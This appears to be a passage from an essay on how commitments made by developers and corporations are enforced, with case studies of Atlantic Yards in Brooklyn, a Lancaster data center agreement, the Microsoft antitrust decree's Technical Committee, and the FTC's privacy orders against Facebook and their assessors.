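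The agency and the developer then wrote the deadline and the charge into their own contract. After that, only the agency was entitled to collect the charge, and the coalition had already traded away its lawsuit. The settlement also created a board to monitor the project's commitments. Michelle de la Uz, who helped negotiate the settlement, later said the coalition had wanted a board with real powers but failed to get one (Oder, 2025, *Is BrooklynSpeaks getting ready to sue over affordable housing, or renegotiate terms?*).

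By the deadline developers had finished 1,374 of the 2,250 apartments, which left 876. (BrooklynSpeaks counts 877.) The charge was therefore

876 × $2,000 = $1,752,000 a month

or about $21 million a year. It is hard to think of a clearer clause. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was certain and the loss was large, so everything depended on whether the enforcer would act.

In February 2025 the agency's chief executive, Hope Knight, told state legislators that it would have to pursue the damages unless a qualified new developer came forward with a plan. Two days before the deadline, Gothamist's *NY lets Brooklyn's Atlantic Yards owner skirt huge penalties* (2025) reported that the agency would suspend the damages and hold Greenland to a new schedule for transferring its development rights. Greenland also missed the new deadline of August 1, and the agency again declined to collect,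 according to Gothamist's *Yet another delay in Atlantic Yards housing plan* (2025). The agency had already chosen in 2022 not to collect the damages due for a public atrium that the developers never built.

At a public meeting on August 6, officials said that Greenland was claiming "unavoidable delay" and had made clear it would sue if the agency tried to collect the fines, which would stall the project, according to Gothamist's *Why did NY waive $5.25M in Atlantic Yards fines?* (2025). Greenland's contract defined unavoidable delay to include government action or restriction, wars and natural disasters. The agency did not accept the claim, and had rejected an earlier version in 2023 because Greenland had not substantiated it within the required 20 days.

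The agency had some reason to be cautious. Greenland had defaulted on hundreds of millions of dollars in loans, so the agency might have collected little even if it had won in court. Jordan Barowitz, a former city housing official, told Gothamist that the project was uneconomical and that collecting fines would make it less likely to be finished. Fines of $21 million a year attached to the site would presumably also have made a new developer harder to find.

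Critics replied that Greenland's foreclosure had already stalled the project for years without a lawsuit. Gib Veconi, a leader of BrooklynSpeaks, said that the investors taking over were sophisticated and knew about the damages when they bought Greenland's debt. The agency also had leverage it does not seem to have used, according to Oder (2025), in *Does developer Greenland USA have a case for Unavoidable Delay?*. Greenland wanted to move the floor space of an unbuilt tower to a site across the street, and only the agency could permit it.

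I find the critics' comparison with the region's transit authority more telling.

Ten local elected officials pointed out in a letter to the governor that the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) had kept collecting what the same investors owed it for the right to build over its railyard. The MTA was collecting its own money and was not responsible for getting the apartments built.

Empire State Development had approved the project and overseen it for two decades, and by June 2026 it had committed $175 million toward a platform over the railyard and was looking for more funding, according to Miller. The agency had little to gain by enforcing the damages clause, because the money would have gone to a housing fund run by the city. Collecting damages would also have weakened the developer it was counting on and might have put the project at risk.

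Public attention did not change this. The missed deadline put Atlantic Yards back in the news, and three members of Congress and at least two mayoral candidates called on the state to collect. The public showed less interest in the meetings where officials had to answer questions. Only one member of the public spoke on August 6, which Oder attributed partly to the weekday afternoon timing and partly to exhaustion.

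### What the community groups could do

BrooklynSpeaks argued that the state could not waive the affordable housing damages without the coalition's consent, because the state agency had signed a settlement with it, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn leaders say NY can't suspend millions in affordable housing penalties*. However, the agency's contract with the developer gives the agency a "right to refrain" from exercising any of its rights. That right does not obviously release the agency from its promises to the coalition, but a court would have to decide. The coalition had not sued by August 2025, and Oder's detailed accounts of the project from mid-2026 mention no suit.

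The coalition had its own reasons to hesitate, since a suit would have cost money and might have endangered the new plan, from which it hoped to win more apartments at lower rents. De la Uz told Gothamist that a suit became more likely the longer the state took to explain its plan, while Veconi said the coalition would rather work with the state.

### Twelve million dollars and a new set of deadlines

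In October 2025 the agency approved a new team of the developer LCOR and Cirrus, a finance company allied with the construction unions. City Limits reported that the agency accepted $12 million in place of the full damages. That is a little under seven months' worth at the contract rate. Oder's *Waiting for the MOU* lists the payments as $4.5 million up front, $2.5 million around the signing of a memorandum on the new plan, and $5 million once the agency's board approves a modified project.

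Officials gave varying accounts of what remained of the original damages. In June 2025, a spokesperson said the agency had not waived them. In August, officials said the damages were not accruing and the agency would not try to collect them if the project failed again. By October, the damages could accrue again if the new plan failed. Under the October deal, the agency could still claim damages dating back to June 2025 if the memorandum was not signed by July 31, 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Cirrus, LCOR Taking Over Pacific Park* (2025). The two sides signed it on July 28.

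The memorandum is not binding. According to Oder's *Belatedly Released State Document Suggests Subsidies Would Exceed $700M*, it would add 2,382 apartments to the project, 366 of them affordable. The developers would have until the end of 2032 to build the platform over the first block of the railyard, and until 2037 to finish the towers there. They could buy a one-year extension for $500,000 and a second for $1 million, and the agency could then grant more time with no stated fee. At the 2014 rate, $500,000 would pay for about nine days' delay on 876 apartments. Once the first buildings open, with about 500 affordable apartments, it would pay for only about twenty days.

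Some of the other terms look more useful. The developers could not open the condominiums or hotel on one site until they had started the platform, and they would have to open the affordable apartments on that site before the condominiums. Los Angeles had used the same idea in its original rule on building permits. Officials can enforce such a term without suing, by withholding a certificate the developer needs, although they can also renegotiate the term.

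The state's approval process was just starting in late September 2026, according to City Limits' *In Atlantic Yards Reboot, New Developers Seek More Subsidies* (2026). Oder expects the process to take 18 months, so the last $5 million will probably not fall due before 2028. Under the 2014 terms, the developer would have owed about $31.5 million by the end of November 2026. Oder reports BrooklynSpeaks' estimate that the total would pass $180 million on the construction schedule now expected.

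### Enforcers who need the project

The Los Angeles coalition could sue directly, and that right helped its land trust get $400,000 in the dormitory dispute. BrooklynSpeaks had to ask an agency to act, and did so without success. But a direct right to sue did not help enforce the 2005 Brooklyn agreement, because its signatories depended on the developer's money. The right seems most useful in negotiations, for a group that can risk a conflict with the company.

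With almost any promise of benefits from a project, the people who care most about the benefits also need the project to go ahead, so very few of them can risk stopping it to enforce the promise. The hotel workers' union in Los Angeles wanted the jobs, and BrooklynSpeaks wanted the apartments, so each had reason to avoid a fight that might stop construction. A remedy is more credible if using it does not threaten the project. The MTA, for example, had Greenland agree to post a $180 million letter of credit, a bank's commitment to pay if the company does not. Nobody had secured the housing damages in this way, and Oder suggests requiring a bond in future.

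Commitments in both cities also had to bind new owners. The Los Angeles CBA applied to anyone who later bought or leased land from AEG, which gave the coalition a claim against Figueroa South Land. In Brooklyn, the apartment deadline bound Greenland after it took over from Forest City Ratner, and only an experienced developer approved by the state could replace Greenland. But in each case the change of owner led to renegotiation, and the developers got easier terms.

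Brooklyn also had a problem that a clause binding later owners would not have solved. Forest City Ratner sold the arena and its basketball team separately from the railyard, the most expensive part of the site. The duty to build the apartments stayed with the railyard, so the arena's profits could no longer help pay for them. The arena and team became very valuable, and their current owner sold a 15 percent stake at a valuation of $5.8 billion, according to City Limits.

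### A data center agreement in Lancaster

Local governments are now negotiating similar agreements with data center developers. Unlike the private agreements that coalitions sign, many of these are contracts with a city or county, which can use its control over land use as leverage, as WRI's *Powering Progress* explains. In 2026, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) looked for examples and at first found only one that was both fully executed and publicly posted, according to FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. That agreement is between the city of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and Chirisa Technology Parks, which is developing two data center campuses there. The researchers found seven more over the summer, some only through public records requests.

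Several of Lancaster's terms are easy to check. Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day, and its noise may not exceed existing levels at nearby homes and parks, with tests before and after the campus opens. The owners must report to the city council every April on their use of clean energy. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* names only the city as an enforcer. If the owners don't fix a breach within the 30 to 60 days they are given, the city can ask for a court order, which could go as far as shutting the data center down. Anyone who buys a campus must take on all the obligations.

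The city also has a stake in the project. The owners will pay $20 million into two local funds, but in installments due as they finance construction and begin operations, so most of the money depends on the campuses going ahead. The city would therefore find it hard to use a shutdown as a remedy. But it has given the developer no tax breaks, and it does not have to rescue the project as New York's agency did. It can also collect a missed payment from a letter of credit without suing first, a protection that the Brooklyn housing damages lacked.

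The nonfinancial promises are less settled. FAS notes that the agreement leaves much of its substance to plans the developer will submit later, such as a hiring plan that will set the percentage goals for local hiring. The agreement also promises 100 percent clean electricity, but the owners may sign long-term energy contracts that fall short of this if they make "significant contributions" to the city's clean energy fund. The city would then receive money when the owners miss a target it is supposed to enforce.

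## The Microsoft antitrust decree, 2002 to 2011

The officials in Brooklyn and Lancaster had a stake in the projects they were supposed to police, but federal judges usually have no stake in the cases they supervise. From 2002 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, supervised an antitrust decree against Microsoft, and much of the work concerned technical manuals.

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. In 2001 an appeals court held that the company had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, mainly by obstructing Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java software. Programmers could have written applications for either one instead of for Windows, which might have made Windows easier to replace. The appeals court also threw out an order to split Microsoft in two. The Justice Department and nine states then settled.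 Nine other states and the District of Columbia sought stricter terms but won a nearly identical judgment, which ran alongside the settlement.

Most of the decree's terms banned things like punishing computer makers that shipped rival software, but Section III.E required Microsoft to license the *communications protocols* that Windows desktops used, without added software, to communicate with Microsoft's own servers. These protocols are the rules for the messages a desktop exchanges with a server when it opens a shared file or logs a user in. The license terms had to be reasonable and the same for everyone. A rival could then build a server that worked as well with Windows as Microsoft's did. Applications were moving onto servers, so the judge and the plaintiffs hoped that such a server might one day threaten Windows as the browser once had.

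Section III.E required Microsoft to make the protocols available "for use" but did not mention documentation, the point that later mattered most. The Justice Department read the section as requiring enough disclosure for a licensee to use everything a protocol could do. *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (Page and Childers, 2007) reports that Microsoft never explicitly endorsed that reading. Microsoft also had no manuals to hand over, because nobody had formally documented these protocols, even inside the company.

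### The Technical Committee

The settlement created a Technical Committee of three software experts to judge such technical work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *(Redlined Version) Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* sets out its powers. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Either side could object to a choice only on grounds of eligibility. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year and could not work for either for two years after their terms ended.

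Microsoft paid the committee's members and their staff on terms the plaintiffs approved. To contest a bill, it had to prove in court that the bill was unreasonable, and it would normally have to cover the committee's legal costs even if it won. Paying for the committee therefore gave Microsoft very little influence over it, which largely addresses the usual concern about monitors funded by the company they oversee.

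The members of the Technical Committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. They could interview any employee, copy any document, and study the Windows source code. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach.

In return for this access, the settlement limited what the committee could do with what it learned. Members could not speak publicly about their work or testify in any court. Nobody could use their findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding. The plaintiffs could follow up the committee's leads, but they had to gather their own proof, using their separate right to inspect Microsoft's records and question its staff. These limits probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk and a lawsuit slower to prepare.

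The states that held out did not want the committee, and the judge did not impose it on them. They later valued its work and hired their own expert, who worked alongside it. Unlike the monitor promised in Brooklyn, the committee started on time. The plaintiffs proposed its first two members nine days after the judge entered the settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Microsoft Corporation* settlement page.

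The committee's access let the plaintiffs deal with some problems before they reached customers. From the summer of 2004, the plaintiffs and the committee reviewed Windows Vista during its development. They obtained changes before its release, particularly to how users choose default programs (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2008).

### Testing the manuals by using them

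At first Microsoft appeared to be meeting its duty. Ten technical writers spent nine months producing more than 5,000 pages on over 100 protocols, and the company began offering licenses in August 2002. For the next year or so, the plaintiffs mostly argued with Microsoft about prices and license terms. In January and April 2004, they told the judge they had received complaints that the documents were incomplete. The committee investigated, and the plaintiffs concluded that the documents needed substantial revision.

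Readers have trouble telling whether a manual is complete, especially if they already know the product. Under a plan agreed in January 2005, the committee's engineers tested the documents by using them to write a small working program, called a *prototype implementation*, for each protocol. If the documents were good enough, the program should have been straightforward to write. When an engineer got stuck, or the documents did not match the actual network traffic, the engineer filed a fault report. Microsoft had 7, 17 or 32 days to resolve each fault, depending on its importance. The parties reported running totals of filed and resolved faults to the judge.

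Microsoft meanwhile agreed to write software, code-named Troika, that would automatically check the documents against real network traffic. By October 2005 the project was at least ten months behind schedule, and Microsoft admitted that it "did not fully appreciate the scale, complexity, cost, and duration" of the work. By January 2006 Microsoft was also missing its deadlines for resolving faults. The committee then tried looking up the answers itself in the source code, but the backlog kept growing.

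These counts come from the parties' reports to the judge, as the District Court and Page and Childers relay them:

| Date | Microsoft staff working on the documents | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 10 | Prototype testing had not begun |
| February–March 2006 | About 83 | Over 1,000 filed, 300 of them resolved |
| June 2007 | About 350 | Over 400 open in the old documents |
| January 2008 | About 630 | Over 900 open in the rewritten documents |

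The last two staff figures include people working on similar documents for the European Commission.

The judge blamed the failure of the first documents on too few people and a poor process. She accepted that the task was new and complex. But the later, better documents required no advance in technology, so Microsoft could have written them from the start. The company came close to conceding this in May 2006, when it told her it "didn't have the exact right resources". It also said the rewritten documents would suit people with limited knowledge of Windows, which suggests that the old ones did not.

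### The 2006 restart and the executive named in the decree

That spring Microsoft asked Robert Muglia, the senior vice president of its server business, to find out what had gone wrong. His team concluded that fixing faults one at a time was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future, and that Microsoft would have to rewrite much of the material. The parties agreed on a series of delivery dates and on templates for three kinds of protocol, and the committee resumed testing as the new documents arrived. The rewritten set eventually exceeded 25,000 pages.

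In early 2007 Microsoft found that its list of protocols was incomplete. It added about thirty, of which ten were new to the next version of Windows for servers, ten should have been on the list all along, and the rest were supplementary. The committee had been testing documents for the protocols Microsoft had identified, so its tests could not reveal a missing one. The parties therefore brought in two consulting firms, one to review how Microsoft had compiled its list and the other to search the source code for anything it had overlooked.

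Microsoft also accepted longer supervision. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006), Section III.E and its supporting terms would run until November 2009 instead of November 2007. The plaintiffs could ask for three more years after that, and Microsoft promised not to oppose the request. A new clause required Microsoft to keep Muglia in direct charge of the rewrite until the judge ordered otherwise for good cause, and to make him available to report to her at hearings. Muglia was senior enough to get engineers assigned to the rewrite, and the clause kept Microsoft from quietly moving him to other work once the crisis had passed.

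In 2003 the judge ordered a joint report on compliance every six months, with a hearing after each. As problems emerged, the interval shrank to about three months, and from January 2006 Microsoft also filed monthly updates. The Justice Department's page lists 30 joint reports between July 2003 and April 2011. Unlike the Los Angeles developer with its missing wage reports, Microsoft had to account for its progress whether or not the press was interested. The judge could also press the company directly. In October 2005 she told Microsoft that if resources were the problem, it should "put them in, whatever it takes to make this work."

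It is hard to say how much of the restart these hearings caused, because Microsoft was also under pressure in Europe. The European Commission had ordered it in 2004 to disclose a related set of protocols. In late 2005 the Commission threatened to fine it €2 million a day over inadequate documents and unreasonable prices, and in July 2006 it fined the company €280.5 million. The American plan started from a specification that Microsoft had agreed on with the Commission's monitor.

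In the United States, by contrast, the plaintiffs had not asked the judge to find a violation. As for the deterrence condition, the committee kept the chance of detection high, and the hearings gave the plaintiffs regular occasions to act. But Microsoft's main loss from being late was that it still had to do the work, under longer supervision. The European fines may have added the larger loss that American enforcement lacked.

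### Why the judge extended the other terms

The rest of the decree was due to expire in November 2007. Ten states and the District of Columbia asked the judge to extend nearly all of it to 2012. The Justice Department opposed them and let the same terms lapse in its own court judgment. If it had been the only enforcer, those terms would have ended on schedule. Having several enforcers made it less likely that the terms would lapse because one of them no longer wanted to enforce them, though Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, think the disagreement casts doubt on dividing the enforcement of national antitrust policy. They may be right as a matter of policy.

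In January 2008 the judge extended the terms to November 2009. She stressed that the extension was not a punishment and praised Microsoft's willingness to negotiate, but found that the company had, "practically speaking", never complied with Section III.E. The parties had intended all the terms to operate together for five years, and without usable documents the terms had not yet done so.

The states had given the judge the example of a licensee that used the protocols to build a server for music and video, and then needed its own media player on Windows desktops. The protocols alone would not get that player to users. Other parts of the decree stopped Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that installed the player, let those makers put its icon on the desktop, and let users make it their default. If these protections expired before the protocol documents were ready, the licensee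 might have a good server but be unable to make full use of it.

Microsoft raised several objections:

- It pointed out that no court had ever found it in breach of the expiring terms. The judge agreed, but noted that the plaintiffs had raised concerns about nearly all of them and had settled each by negotiation.
- The decree mentioned an extension of up to two years for "willful and systematic violations", and Microsoft implied that this was the only route. The judge found nothing in the text that made it so.
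- It argued that the other terms dealt with software running on Windows, while Section III.E dealt with servers, so a delay in one was no reason to extend the other. She replied that both served the same goal of opening the market to competition.
- It said that the media player in the states' example would not need the licensed protocols. She conceded this, but thought that a company selling such a server could still need the other protections.

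She refused to grant an extension to 2012, calling it premature, but left open the possibility of another extension. In April 2009 the parties agreed to extend Section III.E and its supporting terms to at least May 12, 2011, and she approved. Their expiration date was then three and a half years later than the original one.

### Changing a duty without ending it

The judge who approved the settlement in 2002 chose a term of five years, although earlier Justice Department decrees had run for ten. She reasoned that nobody could write a remedy in 2002 that would still suit the software industry in 2012. A short fixed term can tempt a company to wait for it to expire, but other parts of the decree reduced that risk.

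Microsoft's duty covered any relevant protocol in Windows "on or after" the date of the settlement, so new versions of Windows brought new protocols under it without renegotiation. Before she would approve the settlement, the judge also insisted on a clause that let her issue further orders on her own initiative, including orders to modify the decree.

US courts also have a general power to modify their decrees. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, *Rufo v. Inmates of the Suffolk County Jail*, whoever wants a modification must show that circumstances have changed significantly, and the modification must fit the new circumstances. A company could meet this test by showing that new facts had made compliance substantially more onerous. An older case, *United States v. United Shoe Machinery*, lets a court tighten an antitrust decree at the government's request if the decree has not achieved its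 main aims. Kollar-Kotelly did not decide which test applied to Microsoft, because she found that the states had met both. Although Microsoft had caused the delay, it counted as a change of circumstances because neither she nor the parties had foreseen it.

This left plenty of room to change how Microsoft did the work. The parties adopted three successive standards for the documents, scaled back Troika, and switched from patching faults to a rewrite. They also let a term on uniform Windows licenses expire because nobody asked to keep it. But Microsoft still owed the documents after every change. According to the 2006 motion, the modifications did not relieve the company of any of its obligations. Microsoft's delay led to more years of hearings, unlike the missed deadline in Brooklyn, which led to easier terms.

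### Did competition improve?

Microsoft eventually delivered the rewritten documents, but few companies built anything with them. The number of licensees grew from four in July 2003 to 47 in February 2008, but only 16 of the 47 were shipping products. Six had licenses broad enough to build a general-purpose server, the kind of product that might have challenged Windows, but none had built one. Only two licensees came to Microsoft's first free testing event in December 2006.

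Price doesn't explain this shortfall, because Microsoft suspended its royalties in 2006 and put the documents on its website for free in 2008. When the Justice Department surveyed companies that had turned down a license in the program's early years, some objected to the terms or lacked the expertise to assess them, and others said they did not need the protocols. Page and Childers think this lack of need explains most of the shortfall, since developers could add their own software to Windows or use the industry's standard protocols. They also argue that the duty was flawed from the start because it was only loosely connected to Microsoft's illegal conduct and met no proven demand. By 2009 they saw Apple and web-based programs as much stronger threats to Windows than anything Section III.E had produced.

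Page and Childers also object to how the court measured compliance. The judge wanted documents that were "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable", which in practice meant that the committee's engineers could find no more faults. A commercial developer fixes the problems that matter to customers and ships an imperfect product on time. The committee had no customers or shipping date, and Microsoft paid its bills, so neither the committee nor the plaintiffs had much reason to finish. In June 2008, by Microsoft's count, licensees had identified only 12 of the 1,276 open faults. Page and Childers would have judged Microsoft by how well it solved real developers' problems. They note that the European Commission had accepted Microsoft's documents in 2007, once they were good enough to base a software project on.

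In her 2008 opinion, published before that article, the judge had already answered part of the criticism. She described Section III.E as "aspirational", meant to make a rival possible rather than guarantee one. She thought it was too early to call the provision a failure because licensees had never had a complete set of documents. Microsoft argued that web services had already achieved the provision's purpose, and she replied that new licenses would add to whatever progress those services had made.

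Her answer defends the test better than it defends the duty. Counting only licensees' problems would miss companies that looked at poor documents and decided not to license, and a company should not escape a promise because its own delay discouraged the people the promise was meant to help. But the number of licensees grew slowly even as the documents improved and the price fell to zero. This supports Page and Childers's argument that demand was lacking, a problem the committee and the hearings could not fix by making Microsoft write the documents.

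Samba, a project whose software lets other companies' servers share files and printers with Windows desktops, was one developer with a clear use for Microsoft's protocol documentation. It had been working out the protocols by studying network traffic, and obtained a license to the documentation after a European court ruled against Microsoft in 2007.

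## Facebook's privacy orders and their outside assessors

The accounting firm that checked Facebook's privacy practices under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order worked from a list of safeguards that Facebook had written, whereas Microsoft's overseers tested that company's manuals by writing software from them. In April 2017 the accounting firm concluded that Facebook's safeguards were working. Eleven months later, news reports revealed that a political consulting firm had harvested data from millions of Facebook users.

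### The 2012 order

The FTC brought eight charges against Facebook in 2011, mostly for deceiving its users. Rohit Chopra (2019), who later became a commissioner, recounts some of them in his *Dissenting Statement*. Facebook had made public some information that users might have marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It had also told users that outside apps would get only the data they needed, when the apps could get nearly all of it. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) gave it four main duties:

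- It could not misrepresent how well it protected users' information or who could get it.
- It had to tell users clearly, and get their express consent, before sharing information more widely than their privacy settings allowed.
- It had to stop outsiders from getting deleted information from its servers within 30 days of the deletion, with a few exceptions.
- It had to maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks.

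The duty to run a privacy program was the broadest and probably the hardest to enforce. Megan Gray, a Stanford fellow who had worked at the FTC, studied such orders in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). She notes that the FTC would have had to prove a program unreasonable, even though there was arguably no agreement on what "reasonable" meant.

The order was to last until July 2032. If the government filed a complaint in federal court alleging a breach, a new 20-year term would start from the filing date, unless the complaint failed. A breach could therefore extend the order, but only if someone detected it. Because the FTC had issued the order itself, rather than a court, a breach exposed Facebook to civil penalties but not to contempt. The Justice Department would normally seek those penalties.

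Facebook had to hire a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" to assess its privacy program for the first six months and then every two years. An FTC official could reject Facebook's choice. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report but could keep the later ones until the agency asked for them. The assessments covered only the privacy program, so nobody outside Facebook had the regular job of checking whether the company was telling users the truth, which was its first duty.

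### How an assessment differs from an audit

In public, FTC officials called these checks audits. The FTC (2012) announced that Facebook would undergo "biennial privacy audits", and the head of its consumer protection bureau predicted that auditors would make sure companies were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, chose a much narrower kind of check called an *attestation*. (Accountants do class an attestation as a type of audit, so the officials were not strictly wrong.)

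In an attestation, the company's managers write assertions about its privacy program and list the *controls*, or procedures, that support each one. The assessor then looks for evidence that the controls exist and operate as described, and its final opinion compares the company with the managers' own description. An audit in the everyday sense uses criteria fixed in advance, as IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains, so the company cannot choose what it is measured against.

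In an example Gray quotes, an assessor checks whether a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. Another security specialist compared this kind of certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it.

The standard for Google had seven points, including that the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. Facebook's was longer, and in a letter to the FTC released in 2018, the company described its program as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. The order required the assessor to explain why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and complexity, but according to Gray, the assessor mostly repeated the order's wording and referred to the managers' assertions.

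Gray also found that the assessments did not appear to trace where users' data went, test whether users understood what they had agreed to, or compare executives' public promises with the company's practices. Google's first assessment covered a period that the FTC examined in a case about tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version does not mention the case. Gray read heavily redacted copies, so the full reports may have covered some of this. Her main objection, which does not depend on the redactions, is that an assessor who starts from the managers' assertions will rarely find problems that the company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and most FTC privacy cases arise from such problems.

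The order's wording made the problem worse by stating that each assessment "shall" certify that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy. An assessor who found otherwise would have been in the awkward position of denying Facebook, its client, the document the order required.

### The assessment for 2015 to 2017

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years ending on February 11, 2017, and concluded that they were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". MediaPost quotes the end of that sentence, which limits the finding: "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion."

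The Cambridge Analytica data, which came from as many as 87 million people, had left Facebook before this period began. A quiz app collected it in 2014, when Facebook still allowed the practice, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). But Facebook learned in late 2015, well within the period, that the app's developer had broken its rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. 9to5Mac reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale or was required to.

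During the assessment period, Facebook also continued the practice behind the leak, which was giving apps data about their users' friends. It announced in 2014 that it would stop. According to Chopra, it then let existing developers, including the one who supplied Cambridge Analytica, continue for at least another year, and some favored developers continue into 2018. Mapping which companies still received friends' data, the kind of exercise Gray found missing, would presumably have exposed these exceptions.

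Journalists exposed the harvesting in March 2018, and the FTC opened an investigation after their reports. Its staff found, using internal documents, that Facebook had let apps collect excessive data if their developers spent enough on advertising, and had cut off apps whose developers spent less. They also found that Facebook had targeted advertisements using phone numbers that users had given for account security.

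Gray cites a former Facebook employee who told The Guardian that he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to audit outside developers. The order gave him no way to raise his concerns with the assessor, and Gray suggests requiring assessors to consider credible complaints.

Emails obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), an advocacy group that had helped bring about the original case, show that FTC staff questioned the 2015 assessment because it did not explain how Facebook handled companies it had acquired. They had similar doubts about the 2017 assessment. The FTC could have pressed harder, since in 2017 it took another company, Upromise, to court partly for submitting assessments that were too narrow. But the staff's questions were about acquisitions, and the larger failure involved outside apps.

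### What the long term was good for

The 2012 order did little to help anyone detect the failure, but it made the failure much more expensive once reporters found it. Gray explains that in an ordinary FTC privacy case, a company almost never pays anything if its users lost no money. But a company that breaks an existing order can be fined without proof of harm to consumers. When the scandal broke, Facebook's order still had fourteen years to run.

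In the deterrence condition, the order's long term kept the possible loss L high, but the assessments did little to raise p, the chance of detection. Such an order deters a company only to the extent that the company expects someone else to find a violation. The order's length also slightly overstates the company's exposure, because the government has five years to seek civil penalties. Gray notes that it is unclear whether the five years run from the violation or from the agency's discovery of it. If they run from the violation, a company under a 20-year order could escape a fine by hiding the violation for more than five years.

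Gray also thought the threat of massive penalties for breaking such orders was "often overblown". Fifteen months after her study, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken its order.

### The 2019 settlement

According to the Department of Justice, the government's filing described this as the largest civil penalty in any FTC case. The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one. The parties filed the settlement in July 2019, a federal judge approved it in April 2020, and the FTC then issued the new order for another 20 years.

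Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors on its board. Shareholders could remove those directors only for cause and by a two-thirds vote, and the committee had to meet the assessor without management present, according to JD Supra. Only the committee could remove the officers in charge of the privacy program. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and those officers had to certify separately every quarter that the program complied with the order, and every year that the company complied. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certification would expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties.

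The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order* (2019) sets out how the assessor's job changed:

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook, with approval from its privacy committee, the FTC and the Justice Department |
| What the assessor must do | Certify that the controls work | Judge each part of the program, list gaps and weaknesses, and justify the evidence |
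| What Facebook must disclose to the assessor | Not stated | All material facts |
| Working papers | Facebook keeps them for three years | The assessor keeps them for five and cannot withhold them from the FTC as confidential |

The new order also limited how far the assessor could rely on managers' assertions. These changes addressed many of Gray's criticisms, but the order did not adopt her suggestion that the FTC hire the assessor itself and have the company pay. Under the new disclosure rule, Facebook would clearly have to tell its assessor about another incident like Cambridge Analytica.

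The FTC approved the settlement by a vote of 3 to 2. Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, "as long as it creates a paper trail". He thought the penalty was probably smaller than what Facebook had gained by breaking the order, and that the majority had not tried to calculate the gain. He also criticized the release of claims, which covered any breach of the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, and protected Facebook's officers and directors too. He said that investigators had not seen everything and that Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook to court, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*.

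The majority replied that a court was unlikely to order as much, even after years of litigation, and that limits on data collection were a matter for Congress. A judge probably would not have redesigned Facebook's board after a trial. But the release was a major concession, since the FTC was giving up claims over conduct it might not have discovered. Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked, which fits Chopra's view that the company could afford it, although investors may just have been glad of a settlement.

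### A more critical assessor

The first assessment under the new order, by the consulting firm Protiviti, covered the six months to April 2021 and ran to more than 230 pages. The reporter Mike Swift obtained its summary through a records request and described it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (2021). Protiviti said it had not relied on managers' assertions, and it based its evaluation on principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It found the program's structure "appropriately comprehensive" but wrote that "substantial additional work is required".

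This report was much more critical than PwC's, even though Facebook had spent heavily on privacy in between. A likely reason is that the assessor's instructions had changed, and Protiviti had to look for weaknesses. In its covering letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) wrote that the assessor's feedback had led to immediate improvements in several cases, and that the board committee had met the assessor four times in six months. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, accepted the main findings on the company's behalf and described them as normal for such a young program.

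The public could not judge whether that was fair, because Facebook and the FTC blacked out the specific weaknesses before releasing the report. Swift explains that a 2019 Supreme Court decision required the FTC to accept the company's view of what was confidential, unless the agency could show that the company did not treat the information as confidential. Even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed was redacted, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Outsiders also had no simple figure to follow from one assessment to the next, like the numerical targets in Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements.

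### The fight over who can change the order

The FTC acted on the assessor's findings in May 2023, 22 months after receiving the report, when it ordered the company, by then called Meta, to show why it should not face stricter terms. FTC staff had concluded that the number and seriousness of the gaps presented "substantial risks to the public", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023). The agency also accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children. ZwillGen explains that coding errors had let some children join group chats with people their parents had not approved.

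The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from minors' data. It also wanted to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) objected that this would make the assessor the "master of all new launches". It is reasonable to worry about giving a private firm so much power, but the proposal would have given the assessor's findings an automatic consequence. Under the existing order, any consequence depended on the FTC's willingness to act.

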